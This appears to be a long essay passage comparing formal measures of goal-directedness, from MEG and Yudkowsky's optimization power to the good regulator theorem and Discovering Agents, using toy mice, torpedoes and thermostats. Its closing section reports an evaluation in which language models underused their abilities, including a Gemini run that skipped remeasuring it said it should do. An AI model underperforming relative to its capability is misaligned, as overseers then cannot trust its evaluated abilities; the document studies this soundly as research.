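The mouse between two cells is simple enough to score with measures from both families. Suppose five mice take turns in the middle. One always goes towards the cheese, one goes towards it with probability 0.8, one moves at random, one always goes away from it, and one always goes left. The cheese is on the left half the time, and every mouse can see it.

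| Mouse | MEG for cheese | Mean outcome bits | Share of starts that end at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Towards with probability 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column gives MEG in bits. The second gives Yudkowsky's optimization power, averaged over many days, with random moves as the baseline. With that baseline, a day scores 1 bit if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The third gives the share of the two starting arrangements, cheese left and cheese right, from which the mouse reaches the cheese. Flint doesn't propose this score, but it is the simplest one to draw from his definition. The scores were calculated for this comparison, except for the first two MEG scores, which MacDermott and colleagues give as 0.69 and 0.19 nats.

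The last two columns match only because a hit is worth exactly one bit here. If the cheese could be in any of eight cells, a perfect mouse would score 3 bits in the second column but still 1 in the third.

MEG gives the mouse that always moves away from the cheese the maximum score because it doesn't distinguish moving away from moving toward. The outcome measures give the random mouse half the maximum score because it gets the cheese half the time, and they count lucky successes the same as skilful ones.

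MEG also scores the 0.8 mouse much lower than the other measures do, because it measures evidence of goal pursuit. Suppose an observer wants odds of about a thousand to one, or 10 bits, that a mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. The mouse that never errs provides that much evidence in 10 days. The 0.8 mouse provides 0.28 bits a day, so the observer has to watch it for about 36 days.

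Two small changes make MEG and the outcome measure rank the five mice identically. If we give MEG a minus sign for mice that do worse than random, its column becomes 1, 0.28, 0, −1 and 0. If we subtract the random-move score of 0.5 bits from each outcome, the outcome column becomes 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.5 and 0.

The random mouse and the always-left mouse still tie on every measure, as they should when the goal is cheese. If we change the goal to being in the left cell, the always-left mouse gets 1 in all three columns, but that doesn't show that it *wants* to be there. Yudkowsky says we need not suppose that a coin that always lands heads wants to, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behavior fully. Likewise, "it always goes left" fully describes this mouse's behavior. Of the measures here, only the one in *Agents and Devices* includes a comparison with goal-free rules like this.

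The five mice never face a detour, a false signal or a change of circumstances. The lasting differences between the families appear in cases that do include these, and seven older intuitions about purpose help identify such cases.

### Success that is not luck

Sommerhoff guarded against coincidence by requiring a match over a range of cases, whereas Yudkowsky's measure can score a single outcome. When the random mouse happens to get the cheese, it scores the same 1 bit as the mouse that always gets it.

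*Measuring Optimization Power* also contains a partial remedy. If we know a plan's probable consequences, or can measure them repeatedly, we can score the *plan* by how few of all possible plans do at least as well. A mouse in the two-cell example has four fixed plans: towards, away, left and right. "Towards" is the best of the four, so it scores 2 bits. "Left" scores 0.42, because three of the four plans do at least as well, and "away" scores 0. A single lucky outcome no longer changes the score. But four plans are too few to grade competence. The 0.8 mouse also scores 2 bits, since only one fixed plan does at least as well.

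Luck can also inflate MEG estimates when the record is short. MacDermott and colleagues say that an observer who has only recorded behaviour can get an unbiased estimate by averaging over the records. This is true for any single model agent, but MEG uses the best-fitting one, and if the observer picks it after seeing the record, the estimate comes out too high. After one day, the random mouse has gone either towards the cheese or away from it. In either case, a model agent that always goes that way fits perfectly, so the estimate is 1 bit, although the true score is 0. After two days the estimate averages 0.5 bits, and after twenty days about 0.04.

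Orseau and colleagues avoid this by fixing all the weights in advance. Their agent hypothesis averages over every possible error rate, so it gives a first move towards the cheese a probability of one half. Coin-flipping gives it the same probability, so one success is no evidence of a goal. For ten successes in a row, the agent hypothesis gives a probability of 1/11 and coin-flipping gives 1/1,024, so the odds are about 93 to 1 in favour of a goal.

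### Varying the means to a fixed end

Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel all required a purposeful system to reach the same end when circumstances differ. Flint keeps this requirement, but Yudkowsky's formula leaves it out.

MEG arguably also drops the variation in circumstances that was central to Sommerhoff. Among the five mice, the always-left mouse scores zero for cheese, but only because the cheese is on the left exactly half the time. If the cheese is on the left nine days in ten, the same mouse scores 0.53 bits, and if the cheese is always on the left, it scores the full 1 bit, even though it still takes no notice of the cheese.

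Sommerhoff would find no directive correlation in any of these cases, because the mouse responds the same way wherever the cheese is. The share of starts that end at the cheese also stays at one half if we count each arrangement once, however rarely it occurs. MEG does keep the dependence of behaviour on circumstances, but it weights each circumstance by its frequency. The claim is therefore too strong, though it holds in any setting where circumstances hardly vary.

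The best defence of MEG here is that the alternative, an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues, requires an arbitrary choice. That method comes closer to Sommerhoff. It defines an agent as a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. In the mouse example, we would ask whether the mouse would behave differently if someone changed the rule for placing the cheese. To apply the method, someone must first label certain variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw the same causal model with or without those labels, and that the method finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. MEG needs no such labels and gives both drawings the same score.

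Weighting by frequency is also reasonable, because it gives a turret no credit for covering directions that no target ever comes from. An observer who controls the situation can easily restore the variation by tossing a coin to decide where the cheese goes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG on deliberately altered situations may solve the problem, but leave this to future work. Until someone does it, a high score from an environment that never changes is weak evidence of a goal.

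### Correcting error

Flint's definition drops the error signal that Rosenblueth and colleagues required, since a system can satisfy it by recovering from disturbances in any way. The two accounts therefore differ on a ball in a bowl, which recovers without an error signal. They also differ on a machine that constantly receives error signals but overcorrects more and more, so that it never settles on its target.

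The omission also makes failures harder to predict. Someone who knows that a thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor can predict that a lamp beside the sensor will let the room go cold, but someone who knows only the thermostat's basin of attraction has to try the lamp to find out.

Flint's good defence is that some systems recover from disturbance although nobody can point to a single error signal. A tree cut off at the base grows a new trunk. Its cells exchange signals, but we would have trouble finding one that represents how far the tree is from full size. *The ground of optimization* warns against expecting every such system to contain a central mind with central intentions, and demanding a single error signal could lead to much the same mistake.

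The cyberneticians' method also supports Flint. They set out to study objects from the outside, where an observer can see only that an object returns to its course, not the error signal. Flint defines optimization through this recovery, so his definition fits their 1943 method better than their own definition did.

The behavioural-fit measures keep correction only indirectly. When the wind blows an agent off course in CliffWorld, the model predicts the best move from the square where the agent lands. An agent that corrects its course therefore scores well, but so does one that looks up the right move for each square in a table without computing any error.

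### Being able to fail

The outcome measures share Tugby's problem of failure, because they cannot detect a system that pursues a goal but never reaches it. For Flint, a system fails when something pushes it out of its basin, after which he says that it "dies". This describes a salmon that meets a bear quite well, but not one that keeps swimming towards a stream it never had any chance of reaching. Yudkowsky's formula gives 0 bits to an outcome that any random move would equal or beat, whether or not the system tried for something better.

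MEG handles occasional failure better because its model agents cover every level of competence. The mouse that misses the cheese one day in five still shows evidence of wanting it. When failure is systematic, the result can depend on how finely the observer describes the decisions.

The patient with cerebellar disease overshoots with his hand when he tries to drink. If the observer records only whether he pushes his hand back towards the right path or further away from it, he scores the maximum of 1 bit per push, because he always pushes it back. If she also records whether he pushes lightly or hard, there are four options, which we can value at 3 for a light push back, 2 for a hard push back, 1 for a light push away and 0 for a hard push away. The patient always makes the hard push back, which is the second-best option. A model agent with these values can never choose its second-best option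 more often than its best, and the best-fitting one makes the hard push back only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. His score therefore drops to 0.15 bits out of a possible 2.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that finer or coarser variables may change the score, and here the change is large. The patient persistently misjudges force, which the model cannot represent because it includes only a general level of competence that applies to every choice.

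### Acting on beliefs, including false ones

Dennett predicted behaviour from desires and beliefs, and beliefs can be false. Neither Flint nor Yudkowsky includes beliefs in his measure. Flint considers whether a tree can be optimizing without intending to reach its full size, but sets the question aside.

Losing beliefs would matter more for the behavioural-fit measures, because they are supposed to follow Dennett. MEG is criticised for keeping desires but dropping beliefs, because it calculates the value of each action from the true state of the environment. A torpedo that chases a decoy should then get a lower score for wanting to hit ships, even though it is only mistaken about where the ship is. This criticism is partly right.

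Suppose a torpedo hears a ship on one side and a decoy on the other, and always turns towards the louder noise. The table shows what happens as the decoys improve, first when the observer's causal model includes the noises as something the torpedo hears, and then when it includes only the ship's position.

| How often the louder noise is the ship | Share of hits | MEG with the noises in the model | MEG with only the ship's position |
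|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times in 10 | 0.2 | 1, or −1 with a sign | 0.28, or −0.28 with a sign |

In the second row, the torpedo turns towards a decoy one time in five, but this doesn't lower its MEG score if the model includes the noises. The model agent then has the same information as the torpedo about which noise is the ship. Its best choice is to turn towards the louder one, so the model predicts every turn. MEG therefore allows for misleading signals. If the observer leaves the noises out of the model, the torpedo looks exactly like the 0.8 mouse, and she mistakes its lack of information for incompetence.

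MEG does not allow for false beliefs about the *odds*. When the louder noise is the ship only half the time, the torpedo's turns no longer affect its average success, and the score falls to zero. When the decoys are louder still, the torpedo always makes the worse choice. The unsigned measure then returns to 1, and the signed one scores it as a machine for avoiding ships. But the torpedo steers by the same rule throughout, and Dennett could say of all four rows that it wants to hit the ship and believes the ship is the louder noise.

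*Agents and Devices* leaves more room for this, because its agent hypotheses include a model of the environment that may be imperfect. An observer could give the agent a model in which the louder noise is always the ship, and then predict every turn in all four rows. However, the published formula averages over goals and error rates but uses only one environment model, so she would need to know the false belief already. An agent in this theory also revises an uncertain model as evidence comes in, so to represent a torpedo that never learns, she would have to make its belief certain from the start.

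The best defence of MEG is that letting the measurer choose a system's beliefs freely would ruin the measure, because every mouse in the five-mouse table could then be said to want the cheese. MEG can be seen as strictly applying Dennett's starting assumption that a system believes what it ought to, which gives a definite number without any debate about what a torpedo believes.

We can also use MEG to test for a different goal in the torpedo's behaviour. If the target variable is the side with the louder noise, the torpedo scores 1 bit in every row. It then counts as goal-directed, but following a decoy no longer counts as a mistake, because a torpedo whose goal is the louder noise achieves that goal by following the decoy. The feedback theory had the same problem with a cat that pounces on a clockwork mouse. This may be acceptable for a torpedo, but it is a serious loss for an animal or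 a person, whose errors we usually explain by what they believed.

### Choosing efficient means

Dennett's method assumes that a rational agent will take a sensible route to what it wants. The behavioural-fit measures keep this assumption, since they predict the best or nearly the best action at every step.

The outcome measures leave out efficiency. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon would get as many bits as one that took the shortest route. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure doesn't count how many attempts the process needed, and said it depends mostly on the size of the problem. The omission is consistent, since Yudkowsky reserves efficiency for his definition of intelligence, and it lets us credit a slow process such as natural selection with what it achieves. But it also gives a drunk who stumbles about all night before finding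 his front door the same score as a neighbour who walks straight home.

The behavioural-fit measures reward efficiency only when the utility function does. Orseau and colleagues discount later rewards, which makes the shortest route to a balloon the best one. In CliffWorld, every ordinary square carries a one-point penalty, which has a similar effect. Without discounting or penalties, if a mouse has a hundred moves to reach cheese ten squares away, nearly every first move is as good as any other. Knowing the mouse's goal then does little to help an observer predict whether it will set off at once. An observer who wants to reward efficiency therefore has to assume that the system prefers to reach its goal sooner. That assumption is safe for a hungry mouse but would be hard to justify for a tree.

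### A purpose that belongs to the system

Many people feel that a mouse's interest in cheese belongs to the mouse, regardless of who is watching. Sommerhoff's account is consistent with this intuition, but Rosenblueth and colleagues' account is only partly consistent with it.

Flint comes closest to keeping this. *The ground of optimization* describes optimizing systems as things we discover rather than design, like basins in a landscape. A system's tendency to reach certain states is a fact about the system, but someone still has to choose those states as the target. Flint says a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all stop. That is true if the target is a particular arrangement. If the target is "every ball at rest", the table reaches it from any start and after any nudge, much as a ball reaches the bottom of a valley.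 In both cases the energy only turns into heat and nothing improbable happens, so improbability gives no reason to count the valley and exclude the table.

Yudkowsky makes the observer's role explicit by calling his test for adopting the intentional stance more epistemic than physical. He writes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to take that stance towards a human being. Nozick raised this point as an objection to Dennett, but Yudkowsky accepts it. His formula still gives a definite result once someone has supplied the preferences.

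Orseau and colleagues go further and call their definition of agency relative, because the probability that a system is an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. In practice, these are the hypotheses and weights she starts with. MEG doesn't use those weights but still depends on her choice of variables.

One can look inside a system for a goal that belongs more firmly to it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post that came out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can roughly separate it into a goal and a process that pursues it. Its example is a maze-solver that may behave the same whether it searches systematically or follows good rules of thumb.

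The post conjectures, as an open question, that a system that behaves as if it had a goal will also have one inside, perhaps only if the goal is complicated enough and the surroundings diverse enough. The answer depends largely on how much of this behaviour rules of thumb can produce without an internal goal. If the conjecture is true, high scores on the behavioural measures would often indicate a goal inside the system. If it is false, systems with no internal goal could also score highly. Dennett would not object to those scores, because he considered predictive success enough to attribute a goal.

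The fate of all seven intuitions is uneven even within each family:

| Intuition | Older source | Behavioural-fit measures | Outcome-robustness measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success that is not luck | Sommerhoff | Kept, though MEG overrates short records | Flint requires a reliable tendency; Yudkowsky can credit a fluke |
| Varying the means to a fixed end | Braithwaite, Sommerhoff, Nagel | Kept for circumstances that actually vary | Kept by Flint, absent from Yudkowsky's formula |
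| Correcting error | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Kept only as the best next move after a disturbance | Flint keeps the recovery and drops the signal; Yudkowsky drops both |
| Being able to fail | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Kept as a general level of competence | A system that always fails looks like one with no goal |
| Acting on beliefs, including false ones | Perry, Dennett | *Agents and Devices* allows for them; MEG allows for misleading signals only | Dropped |
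| Choosing efficient means | Dennett | Kept if the utility function penalises delay | Dropped |
| A purpose that belongs to the system | Rosenblueth and colleagues, Sommerhoff | Relative to the observer's hypotheses or variables | The tendency belongs to the system, but an observer supplies the target or preferences |

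## Attempts to join regulation with belief

The outcome measures leave out beliefs, and the behavioural-fit measures give little weight to what a system would do in circumstances it rarely meets. Several researchers have tried to account for both. Ashby, who had already described adaptation as a kind of stability, made the earliest attempt with the engineer Roger Conant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they tried to prove that nothing can regulate a system successfully without being, in some sense, a model of it.

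### Regulators as models

Conant and Ashby credit Sommerhoff for their definition of regulation. Their example is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. Disturbances such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight are what Sommerhoff calls the coenetic variable. The hunter regulates well, or in Sommerhoff's terms achieves directive correlation, if his response fits the bird's flight so that the shot hits, whatever the disturbances.

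Conant and Ashby call negative feedback, or correction by error, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them entirely. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues had used correction by error to define teleological behaviour.

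Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, and in that sense it is a model of the system.

The gun with three target positions shows how the proof works. Suppose the gunner sometimes hits and sometimes misses when the target stands at 10 degrees. He could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability towards whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without changing the results,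 which leaves one response for each state.

### Less than the title claims

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, even on its own terms. They add that John Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed this out in blog posts.

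Using entropy causes a worse problem, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. If a gunner always misses, the entropy of his outcomes is zero, just as it would be if he always hit. He has two ways to miss for each target position. He is an optimal but unnecessarily complex regulator if he chooses between them by tossing a coin, and he becomes a model of the target once he settles on one for each position. Conant and Ashby began with Sommerhoff's set of good outcomes, but their proof doesn't use it.

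Their notion of a model is also very weak. A gun that fires in every direction at once hits the target wherever it stands. The gun counts as a model of the target's position even though its response never varies, because a constant response is still a function of that position. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the true state of the system, so the regulator never has to infer it from incomplete evidence, which is what people usually need a model for.

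Later versions repair some of this. johnswentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility and allows for imperfect knowledge, with the stated aim of making the notion of a model less "silly". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the system's state and the regulator's response fully determine the outcome. The explainer *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* calls the original result "pretty neat" despite the criticism. That praise seems fair if the result is read as a proof that an optimal regulator gains nothing by responding at random. The theorem does not support Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the brain must model its environment.

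### How an observer can attribute beliefs to a regulator

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks apparently without an internal model. Virgo and colleagues redefine "model" to try to reconcile these agents with the claim that every good regulator has a model. They follow Ashby in treating organisms as regulators of their own internal variables, and they present their notion of a model as part of a research programme that aims to formalise Dennett's intentional stance.

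In their set-up, the agent's internal state determines its action at each time step. The environment changes in response and sends back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if the observer can find a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it.

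We can apply this to a simple thermostat. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor then reports whether the room is below 20 degrees. If it is, the thermostat goes to "on", and otherwise to "off". The observer counts 19, 20 and 21 degrees as good. The largest regulating set then has four combinations:

| Thermostat | Room | Room one step later | Sensor reading | Thermostat one step later |
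|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19° | 20° | 20 or above | Off |
| On | 20° | 21° | 20 or above | Off |
| Off | 20° | 19° | Below 20 | On |
| Off | 21° | 20° | 20 or above | Off |

Each row leads to a combination that is also in the table, so the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees.

The thermostat's "belief" in each state is the list of temperatures that the regulating set pairs with that state: 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change reasonably. Someone who knows that a room is at 19 or 20 degrees and heats it for one step will conclude that it is now at 20 or 21, which is also the thermostat's belief once it has switched off.

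A careful reasoner would sometimes know more than the thermostat. If she knows the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, turns off the heater and then reads "below 20", she can conclude that it is exactly 19. The thermostat believes only that it is 19 or 20. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, but they do not allow its beliefs to rule out a state that the evidence leaves possible.

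The observer derives the thermostat's goal from the good set in the same way. In either state, the goal is for the room to be between 19 and 21 degrees, and the derived beliefs always imply that it is. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent meets their definition of a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs derived from the regulating set update consistently, allow at least one possibility in at least one agent state, and always imply that the goal is met. The good set may concern only the agent's own internal state, such as its body temperature, but the beliefs are still about its environment.

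An observer can also attribute false beliefs to an agent, because the environment the agent believes it is in may differ from the real one. If a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor makes it always read "20 or above", the thermostat stays off while the room cools to 10 degrees. We can still say that the thermostat believes it is in a normal room at 20 or 21 degrees, since each new reading is consistent with that belief. A reasoner with perfect memory would know by the second reading that something was wrong, but the thermostat does not detect the error. The 1943 feedback account had no way to describe this kind of mistake.

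### Compatible but not equivalent

The theorem makes the cybernetic and Dennettian accounts compatible, since an observer who has described a system as a regulator can also describe it in terms of beliefs and desires. Although the theorem works in both directions, it doesn't make the accounts equivalent, because Dennett required such a description to help predict the system, a condition the theorem doesn't include.

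Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and keeps a door where people want it. Their theorem allows an observer to say that the doorstop believes the door is in one of the right positions and will stay there. This belief is as useless for prediction as the desires of Dennett's lectern. Virgo and colleagues call such interpretations trivial because the beliefs never change. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and talks to witnesses. Most systems of interest fall between the two, but the paper contains no measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

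The theorem also requires less than the outcome measures do. A pencil balanced on its point stays upright if nothing disturbs it. That single state is a regulating set, so the pencil is a good regulator of its own position, although the slightest draught would knock it over. Flint would require the pencil to return to its position from a wider range of states. An observer can strengthen the test by including draughts in the environment, but the definition does not require this.

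The beliefs also depend on the observer. The first and third rows of the thermostat table form a regulating set on their own, since each leads to the other. An observer who chooses that smaller set will interpret the thermostat as always certain of the exact temperature, although the thermostat has not changed. Virgo and colleagues accept that different observers may attribute different beliefs and goals to the same system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), which applies the theorem to a different kind of system, keeps this qualification.

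*Formalising the intentional stance 1* also shows how little it takes to attribute goals and beliefs. The paper describes both together as a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal that the system cannot observe. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. Every system, even one that behaves randomly, fits at least one teleo-environment, because any behaviour is optimal if success is equally likely whatever the system does. A teleo-environment can specify a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic.

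The system updates these attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, but also assumes that it has not succeeded yet. For example, a castaway may light a signal fire and be unable to tell whether a passing ship has seen it. She should plan her next fire as though nobody has, because if somebody has, the next fire makes no difference. Her desires therefore affect how she should reason about the facts, which makes it harder to separate her goal from her beliefs.

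Virgo and colleagues' theorem also does not allow for partial success. A mouse that gets the cheese eight days in ten is not a good regulator, because it sometimes leaves the good set. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance. It therefore cannot be used to convert a behavioural-fit score into an outcome-robustness score.

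### Changing what the mouse's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and presents this as a version of Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". A rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the water as effectively as a plug made for it, but the definition excludes the rock because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

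Their mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it headed for with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

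| Chance of ending up on the side it heads for | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

In the third row, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so it has to head left to end up on the right. The experimenter keeps each setting for many rounds so the mouse can learn. If its policy then changes with the setting, the mouse is an agent by this definition.

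A further experiment could separate ends from means. The experimenter would start handing out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stopped adapting to the ice, that would show it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. MEG cannot separate means from ends in this way.

The test also restores the variation in circumstances that Sommerhoff required. A mouse that always goes left gets the highest possible MEG score when the cheese is always on the left. Kenton and colleagues would move the cheese to the right for a few weeks and see that the mouse still went left. They compare their definition with the views of Ashby, Wiener and Dennett but do not cite Sommerhoff. Their account shares structure with his, but there is no sign that they derived it from his.

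Kenton and colleagues' requirement is stricter than Sommerhoff's. Sommerhoff's gunner follows one rule, to point the gun at the target, and the gun's bearing varies because the target's does. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rule would change if, say, someone rewired the controls so that turning the wheel left moved the gun right. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold.

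The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes. Sommerhoff used longer time scales in a similar way, as with the hare's winter coat.

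A drawback of the test is that it gives only a yes or a no. A mouse that makes occasional mistakes passes, as a perfect one does, provided its policy adapts to where the cheese is. A mouse that always avoids cheese also passes, because its policy depends on the cheese's location too. MacDermott and colleagues argue that a continuous measure better fits Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees.

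They also object that the method assumes some of the variables represent agents' utilities. This is only partly right, since Kenton and colleagues' algorithm infers from the experiments which variables are decisions and which are goals. But it is limited to the variables the experimenter has included. If she leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. She also has to specify which variables describe lasting rules, such as how slippery the ice is, and which describe events in a single round.

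The algorithm is guaranteed to label everything correctly only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy available and that separate agents have separate goals. When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm labels all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

### Having an ability and using it

A mouse that fails to adapt to the ice may be unable to work out the better move, or may not be trying to get the cheese. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these explanations by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

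goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score).

The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's persistence, which also subtracts what chance would achieve. But the formula compares the system with the best a system of its ability could do, so a clumsy system can still get the full score of 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with three, four or five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

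With five blocks, choosing two at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and choosing perfectly gives 17.5. Suppose that one model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16.5. Its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A second model also averages 16.5, but it measures too poorly to do any better, so it scores 1.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to estimate the height of a single block, with no tower to build. They recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They did something similar for three harder tasks. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five was replaced by a random one and irrelevant text from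 Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were over 10 centimetres, although every block in the game is shorter than that.

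The results support the distinction between having an ability and using it. No model built the two towers perfectly under disturbance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on that task because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly when tested on that alone, but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something that isn't specific to one task.

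A longer conversation might also have made the models worse at measuring. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length was not the whole explanation.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues say that even the encouraged model remained far below what it could have done. This is hard to reconcile with their other finding, that on the same task the model came so close to full goal-directedness that they could not be sure it fell short.

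The paper that proposes the new measure criticises earlier ones, including MEG, for equating goal-directedness with task performance. This is not quite fair to MEG, which gives its highest score even to a mouse that always avoids the cheese. But MEG gives a lower score to a mouse that misses the cheese only because it is clumsy, which the new measure avoids doing. In other respects the new measure is an outcome measure, since it compares results with chance and does not account for what the model believes.

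The main weakness of Everitt and colleagues' measure is that it estimates a model's abilities from tasks on which the model may also not be using them fully. A model that measured every block only twice, whether or not it had a tower to build, could score 1, the score for full use of its abilities, even when it could easily have done better. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is fully using its abilities than a low score is that it isn't.

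The score also covers only the goal stated in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly. If the model stops measuring early for that reason, it scores low on building tall towers even though it is successfully pursuing another goal.
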